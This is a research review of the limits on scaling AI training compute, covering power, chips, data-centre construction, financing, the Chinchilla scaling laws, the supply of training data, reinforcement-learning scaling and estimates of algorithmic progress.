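Training time is likely to be the first limit that developers reach. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs.

Very long training runs are not worthwhile because chips and methods keep improving. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start now, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If a run lasts L years and g is the combined growth rate of chips and methods, the effective compute it delivers by a fixed date is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6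 months. On the current trend, runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster progress in design would tighten the limit on the length of training runs. If automated research improved methods tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would fall to about 4.6 months, because a model that took nine months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. This is one of the few ways success in automated design would directly reduce the scale of a training run. This estimate assumes, however, that a run cannot use improvements made after it starts. Developers can add new chips partway through and apply new post-training methods to a pretrained model, so the real limit is probably looser.

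Once training runs stop getting longer, a company that wants to keep compute growing at the same rate has to make up the difference with more chips, which need more electricity.

### Electricity

The 2024 report found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity was likely to be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected power demand to grow much less than 5,000-fold, because chips would be four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would halve the energy needed again, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 GW. A later analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated that the largest run in 2030 would need 4–16 GW.

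Total US generating capacity is about 1,200 GW, so the problem is getting several gigawatts to one place quickly, not a national shortage. The 2024 report estimated that single campuses of 1–5 GW were likely by 2030, and that a company could get 2–45 GW by spreading a training run over several regions. It concluded that the connections between data centres were a smaller obstacle than the power supply.

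Construction since then has been faster than that range required. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached about 1.1 GW in 2026, at a cost of $35 billion. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW in 2028. Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown faster than power capacity, which implies that computation per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, compared with the 1.28 that the report assumed.

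Training Grok 4 took about 1/400 of the forecast 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Training compute would reach the forecast level by early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, or by late 2029 if it grew fourfold. The forecast is therefore still plausible, but no published training run shows that developers are keeping up that rate of growth.

### Chips and memory

The 2024 report estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for one developer to train on 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If the total keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 400 million in 2029, and a developer with a quarter of them would have 100 million. At that rate, chip supply also seems on course for the central estimate.

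According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips next to the processor) and the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than making the processors themselves. The 2024 report had identified the same two constraints. Memory was still short in April 2026, when TechInsights named it as one of the factors that would shape the next phase of competition. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

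Even with unlimited chips, the speed of a single training run is limited. It must process data in a sequence of steps, each of which takes a minimum amount of time, and processing more data in each step eventually stops helping. Epoch AI estimated that this limits a run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. That is at least 15 times the run it thought feasible by 2030, so the limit is unlikely to matter this decade.

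### Building data centres

Companies have to start building computing capacity well before they need it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that larger clusters generally take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but clusters of that size more typically took one to two years, and sites needing more than a gigawatt took one to three. If compute is to grow fivefold a year and a site takes two years to build, a company has to plan for 25 times its current compute before it knows how much its current models will earn.

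Builders are ahead of some of these expectations. The same analysis projected Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but a later site-by-site record from Epoch AI shows it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Even so, known plans fall short of the recent trend, in which the capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months. The largest in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the trend continued, the largest site would have about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest planned for that date is Hyperion, whose 3.7 million implies a doubling time of about 11 months. Some companies may have larger plans that Epoch AI does not know about, or may train across several sites.

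Residents, utilities and regulators can also delay a site or persuade a company to abandon it, and a list of planned sites is little guide to how often this will happen. Amazon, for example, contracted for 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, but two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying. They argued that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of the cost of the grid. Delays are already affecting spending. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

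### Finance

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. A forecast reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share of capital spending at about 75% for these four companies and Oracle. Spending forecasts have tended to be too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

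The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their existing businesses. Capital spending at the same five companies has been growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so in the second. The companies are still very profitable, but further growth in spending now depends on borrowing or selling shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion in equity.

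So far investors have been willing to provide the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic did not borrow most of this itself. In the largest deal, investors lend to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, covers most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the main, Broadcom-backed part of the debt but demanded 8.5% on a riskier part without that backing. The lower rate therefore partly reflects confidence in Broadcom, and a downturn in AI would hurt both Broadcom and its customers.

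Some people in the industry already see capital as the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 4–16 GW needed for the largest training run of 2030 would cost $200–800 billion. The upper end is more than the four largest spenders plan to invest in total this year.

The longer-term constraint is the size of the economy. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading companies have taken most of the world's chips, that spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold each year, even allowing for better chips. After four such years, it would exceed $16 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise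 compute would still grow, but more slowly, since a constant budget adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

People disagree about when growth will slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can probably continue until 2030. It lists changes in investor sentiment, regulation, supply shortages and the automation of AI research as the most likely reasons those trends would change. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. These forecasts differ by only a few years, and neither predicts that spending will keep growing at its present rate indefinitely.

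Rising spending suggests that companies and lenders expect a return, but they can all be wrong at once, especially when competitors fear falling behind. Revenue is better evidence that the spending is worthwhile. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the start of the year. But customers pay for a finished model, so revenue does not show how much of the model's quality came from a larger training run, or whether better methods could have achieved the same result for less money. Answering those questions requires comparing models that differ in training compute and little else.

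## Experiments on what larger training runs gain, and on the supply of data

Researchers find scaling laws by training many models with the same method, varying only the size of the network and the amount of data, and fitting a curve to the results. Developers depend on these curves because they can usually afford only one run at the largest size, and have to choose its settings based on much smaller runs.

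### How researchers measure a scaling law

Most scaling laws for pretraining predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p over a large sample of tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling law for language models in 2020. They found that loss fell as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut it by the same percentage, about 11% according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*. They also concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the network 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's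 Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and their developers trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one method, they fixed a compute budget and trained networks of different sizes. A very small network cannot make good use of the data, while a very large one uses up the budget before it has trained on much data, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size changed. Two other methods gave similar results. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportions, which works out at roughly 20 tokens for each parameter.

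The disagreement came mostly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the final steps at a low rate reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, while the rate was still high. Training on less data therefore looked worse than it was, and larger networks looked like the better use of compute. Their models were also smaller, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters.

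Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is only one pair of models, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, but the gap is large and came mostly from dividing the same compute better between model size and data.

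### What the formula implies

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the extra losses from a finite network and finite data, respectively. A and B set the size of those terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute, C, is about 6ND.

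| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from finite network (A/N^a) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from finite data (B/D^b) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. According to the formula, even an infinitely large network trained on 300 billion tokens would do no better than Chinchilla.

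The formula also gives the return on extra compute. To minimise the last two terms, which together are the reducible loss, for a fixed C, a developer has to keep them in a constant ratio. This means increasing N in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). The reducible loss then falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With Chinchilla's exponents, that power is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.1535, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.1535)). If training compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about 2.8 years (ln 90 / ln 5).

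These numbers are less certain than the equal-proportions rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and found that the published values did not fit it well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have reproduced the rule and that it holds up under sizable perturbations. The worked example is more sensitive to the exponents. If both were 0.35, halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times the compute, or 2.5 years. The fits also diverge when extrapolated. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gives an optimal 216 trillion tokens and another gives 1,426 trillion.

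The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same relationship as a failure. He points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would treat the need for ever larger multiples as proof that the approach was scaling badly. Ord compares it to brute force, which means trying every possible solution in turn. By Chinchilla's exponents, each of these 70-fold increases removed about 48% of the reducible loss.

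Ord's arithmetic is right, but whether it amounts to a failure depends on how much each halving is worth, which the formula doesn't measure. As long as compute grows exponentially, progress stays fairly steady despite the law's steeply diminishing returns. The same law implies that progress from this source will slow as soon as the growth in compute does.

### Lower loss and greater ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are of little interest. A model can lower its loss by getting better at guessing commas and common phrases without getting better at algebra. It can also learn a rare but valuable skill that barely changes its loss. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, although its predicted loss was only about 3% lower. It did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

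In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The first is that error falls as a power of compute, which is precise enough for an experiment to refute. The second is that new abilities appear as error falls. They argue that no experiment could refute this claim, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. The evidence for scaling laws mostly supports the first, weaker claim, though investors in larger training runs are presumably hoping that the second is true.

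Comparing models from the same family in Epoch AI's capability index gives some idea of how much ability larger training runs add. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. The larger model scored 113.6 and the smaller one 98.4. In the Llama 3.1 family a year later, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion added only 3.5. Larger models generally scored higher, although the 34-billion Llama 2 scored slightly below the 13-billion one, and the weaker models' scores are uncertain by several points either way. The smaller gain from 70 to 405 billion could mean diminishing returns or reflect the limits of the index.

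### The supply of human-written text

If data should grow in proportion to parameters, then a fivefold increase in compute each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer who will serve millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, and a small network trained for much longer, or "overtrained", is cheaper to run.

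*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in 2024, moving the central date to 2028, mainly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models can learn from the same text more than once.

Their revised estimate starts with about 250 billion pages in Google's index, at about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they get 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that repeating it during training can make it worth up to five times as many tokens. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with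 a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

A compute-optimal run on all of this text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 times the compute for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would reach that size in 2028. A run with five times as many tokens per parameter would use all the text at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same trend reaches in early 2027. These dates are probably too early, since Grok 4's total includes a lot of reinforcement learning, which does not use up web text.

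Running out of data would not stop progress at once. A developer could keep enlarging the network while holding the data fixed, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains would level off after the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. Using private messages and social media posts might delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but rival companies each hold only part of this data, and using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it.

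### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to repeat it. Villalobos and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and others that repetition can make up for losing as much as 75% of the text, which means training on the remaining quarter four times. Further passes add less and less. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to account for repetition by counting unique tokens separately from tokens processed. Its refits use five published sets of runs, none of which covers the whole range of network sizes, data and repetition. Chinchilla's own set provides no information about repetition because no text was repeated in those runs.

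In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model with a fixed supply of text and unlimited compute. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over this text made the loss rise again, because the network memorised it and predicted new text less well. This contradicts the formula fitted by Muennighoff and his co-authors, in which extra passes never hurt. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so using a larger network did not solve the problem.

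Two changes helped. The first was to increase weight decay, a setting that continually pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value here was about 30 times higher than the 0.1 developers usually use. With that change, larger networks were reliably better again, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43, its prediction for a single infinitely large network. The second change was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter networks together achieved a loss below 3.43. This may be because each network, starting from different random parameters, learns to rely on different clues in the text.

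Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match both changes combined. The optimal compute for a run rises with the square of the data, so a gain of that size at the frontier would support about 27 times as much compute, or two more years of growth at the recent rate. It is very uncertain whether the gain would hold at that scale, because the effective stock of text is more than a million times larger than their 200 million tokens, and the extrapolation is very long even from their tests at higher token counts.

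In this experiment, plain scaling stopped working when the data ran short, and a change of method made extra compute useful again. People found the change, but much of it was tuning three numbers (weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data) until no adjustment to any of them helped, which is about the easiest kind of design work to automate.

### Synthetic data

Models can also write their own training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, so such text is plentiful. In several experiments they review, models trained again and again on model output lost the rarer features of human writing and became repetitive. Mixing in human text reduced the damage. Synthetic data worked much better where a program could check it, as in AlphaGeometry, which learned entirely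 from generated geometry problems.

Later evidence is a little more encouraging about ordinary text. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the student reached a lower loss than its teacher. But this was only one round of copying, and the earlier failures came from many rounds. Developers may end up training on model output even if they don't plan to. Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study that used Internet Archive data and estimated that 35% of newly published web material was AI-written.

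The most successful use of synthetic data has been reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model trains on its own attempts, so the supply of data depends on the number of such problems and on compute, rather than on how much people have written.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour). Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems, had the model try each one 16 times at regular intervals, and recorded its average pass rate. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

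R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after using compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B have different meanings in the Chinchilla formula.) If B is 1, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at nine times C_mid, and any further compute can add only the last tenth.

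Some choices of method changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, no amount of extra compute would have achieved this under the old setting. Other choices, including the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives. For the same reason, an automated search that judges candidate designs by trials that use little compute can pick the wrong one.

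The ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. The predictions cover a much shorter range than those of pretraining laws. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, which is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that predictions held up to twice the compute in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Most runs end long before the curve flattens, so a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate, fitted just as well, though it must eventually fail because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

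Compute for reinforcement learning grew very fast partly because it started small. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. A developer starting from 3.75% can multiply reinforcement learning compute by about 27 before it matches pretraining compute. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute, unless pretraining's share shrinks.

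### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also use more compute after training by letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts and choose among them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this approach prominent. Ord's objection applies here too, because o1's results improved steadily only as the compute for each answer grew exponentially. A company also has to pay for longer reasoning on every question, whereas it pays for a training run only once.

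OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models that use more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI's index gives a rough measure of how much the extra compute improves performance.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 |

A gain of two or three points equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The uncertainty intervals overlap for all three pairs, but each pair shows a gain. Extra compute per answer therefore helps, but it seems to add modestly to what training has already produced.

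### The claim that pretraining had hit a limit

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest models had fallen short of the company's hopes, and Bloomberg published a similar report covering Google's Gemini. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* noted that the largest versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 had been expected but had not appeared. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

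There was a decent case for the claim at the time. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and no release since had felt like a comparable leap. The supply of good text looked finite, and the scaling laws predict that each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last. Interconnects suggested that both sides could be right, because larger runs could still be lowering the loss as predicted while average users noticed less and less difference. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl called it premature to declare the death of model scaling and remarked that industry insiders had changed their story very quickly.

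The first big test came in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model up to then. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, the best result for any model without a reasoning stage and eight points above the latest GPT-4o. But o1, which was trained to reason, had scored 142.7 two months earlier, so more pretraining had helped, but less than reasoning training had.

DeepSeek's models give a closer comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. The 6.6-point gain came from post-training and longer answers. If R1's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as that of its predecessor, R1-Zero, it used only a few per cent as much as pretraining.

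Epoch AI finds the same break across the whole frontier. It fitted one straight line to the ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Extending the first line to the release of Claude Fable 5 gives a score of about 144, and the model scored 162.5.

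The evidence that reasoning models caused the change is weaker. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. In a later report, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. It found none on an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on that kind of task in reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may be partly confined to the tasks they train for. There were also few early results on that test, which makes an acceleration harder to detect.

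Larger models also continued to bring gains. Scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 family rose from 140.6 in July 2025 to 151.0 in April 2026, while the models stayed at about 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, then scored 157.3 in July 2026. The K2 models show how much a network can improve through better training without getting larger. K3's six-point gain in three months suggests that the extra size helped too, although Moonshot AI changed other things at the same time.

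### Hooker's case against scaling

*On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. It takes up a question Hooker had asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), whether bigger is always better. The 2025 essay's main evidence is that small recent models beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post on the essay, Hooker found the same pattern across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that results on actual tasks are much less consistent.

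The second point is well supported. The comparisons of size are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3 and more than Chinchilla. Part of its advantage came from the amount of data, which scaling also increases. The examples also compare an old method with a newer one. Within each Llama family, where the method was much the same, the largest model was always the best.

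Other replies come from people who build models. An essay by the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, excerpted in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), describes senior engineers who publicly doubted scaling through 2023 and 2024, then quietly began using the systems in 2025. This is good evidence that the models had become useful, but it does not separate the effect of compute from that of better training. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) is closer to Hooker's position. It accepts that more compute makes models better, but warns, from its author's experience, that getting the gain takes a great deal of careful engineering. Khatri and colleagues' results fit that view well, because a small change in numerical precision changed the performance ceiling of a whole training method.

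## How much past progress came from scale and how much from better methods

Developers tend to change a model's size, data and method all at once, so comparing two models rarely shows why the newer one is better. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate statistically how much each change contributed, using data on many models. Most find that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to ten each year. These figures are rough, and more recent experiments suggest that much of the gain depended on training runs growing, or came from better data.

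### Crediting the remainder to better methods

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of an improvement the extra compute would have produced by itself and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the economic growth that economists attribute to technology after accounting for additional workers and machines.

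Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP answers half the questions on a test correctly, and two years later another model gets the same score with 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. This calculation doesn't show whether the drop came from a better architecture, cleaner data or practice on similar questions, or whether it only appears because one model's compute was estimated wrongly.

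Ho and colleagues applied this approach to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each model predicted standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and multiplied the numbers of parameters and training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. In the fitted formula, a 2020 model therefore behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

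Between 2014 and 2023, better methods produced a compounded gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58% and better methods 42%. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, compute accounted for 60–95% of the progress. The share from better methods was 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 13% between a 2018 transformer and Gopher in 2021. Ho and colleagues think this share fell mainly because compute grew faster, since they found no sign that methods were improving more slowly.

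### Estimates from three to ten times a year

That study covered only pretraining. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also covers post-training, because it uses METR's time horizons. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to measure the effect of extra compute on the horizon when the method stays the same. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Horizons had been doubling every seven months, and without better methods, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to sustain that. Training compute had grown only about fourfold a year, so better methods must have contributed the equivalent of about 3.5 times more compute each year.

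This estimate relies on only two families of models, which is limited evidence, and the gains from extra compute flattened somewhat at the largest sizes. If extra compute helps frontier models less than it helped these two families, better methods must account for more of the progress than estimated.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates that progress from better methods is about tenfold a year across all of training. He based this on a review of other people's estimates and his own, and says his figure might change from day to day. One input was *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that the compute needed for a given level of benchmark performance fell about sixfold a year. Another was evidence that the first reasoning models improved on some tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times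 the compute. Estimates of pretraining miss this gain.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and some post-training | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

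People inside AI companies have better data but publish little of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year.

The estimates' ranges overlap, so they don't contradict each other, but they share a weakness. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that Ho and colleagues assume all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how their methods perform in small trials. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If good methods let developers use less data,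 the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%.

Whitfill also points out that extra data reduced loss much faster in controlled experiments than in Ho and colleagues' dataset. Taken at face value, this means Ho and colleagues' estimated growth rate is nine times too high, which would shrink a threefold yearly gain to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Some direct comparisons are also hard to reconcile with such a low figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, and Epoch AI calculates from this case that methods improved two- to fivefold a year.

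In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed scores on a harder version of MMLU for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for differences between developers. They found that methods that spread across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Even so, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, because the best model's compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000.

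That factor looks too high. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and ends with GPT-4.5, which by that factor would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times as much as Grok 4. OpenAI has not disclosed the real figure, and a lower one would mean that better methods account for more of the improvement.

Better methods mattered more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. But some of these savings depend on compute that the calculation leaves out, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

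### Methods that gain more at larger scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the 22,000-fold gain in actual training runs, but at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

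The researchers began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring the effect. They varied the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the function each neuron applies to its inputs, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. Most changes reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, which is too high because the improvements overlap. Published estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise the total to about 76.

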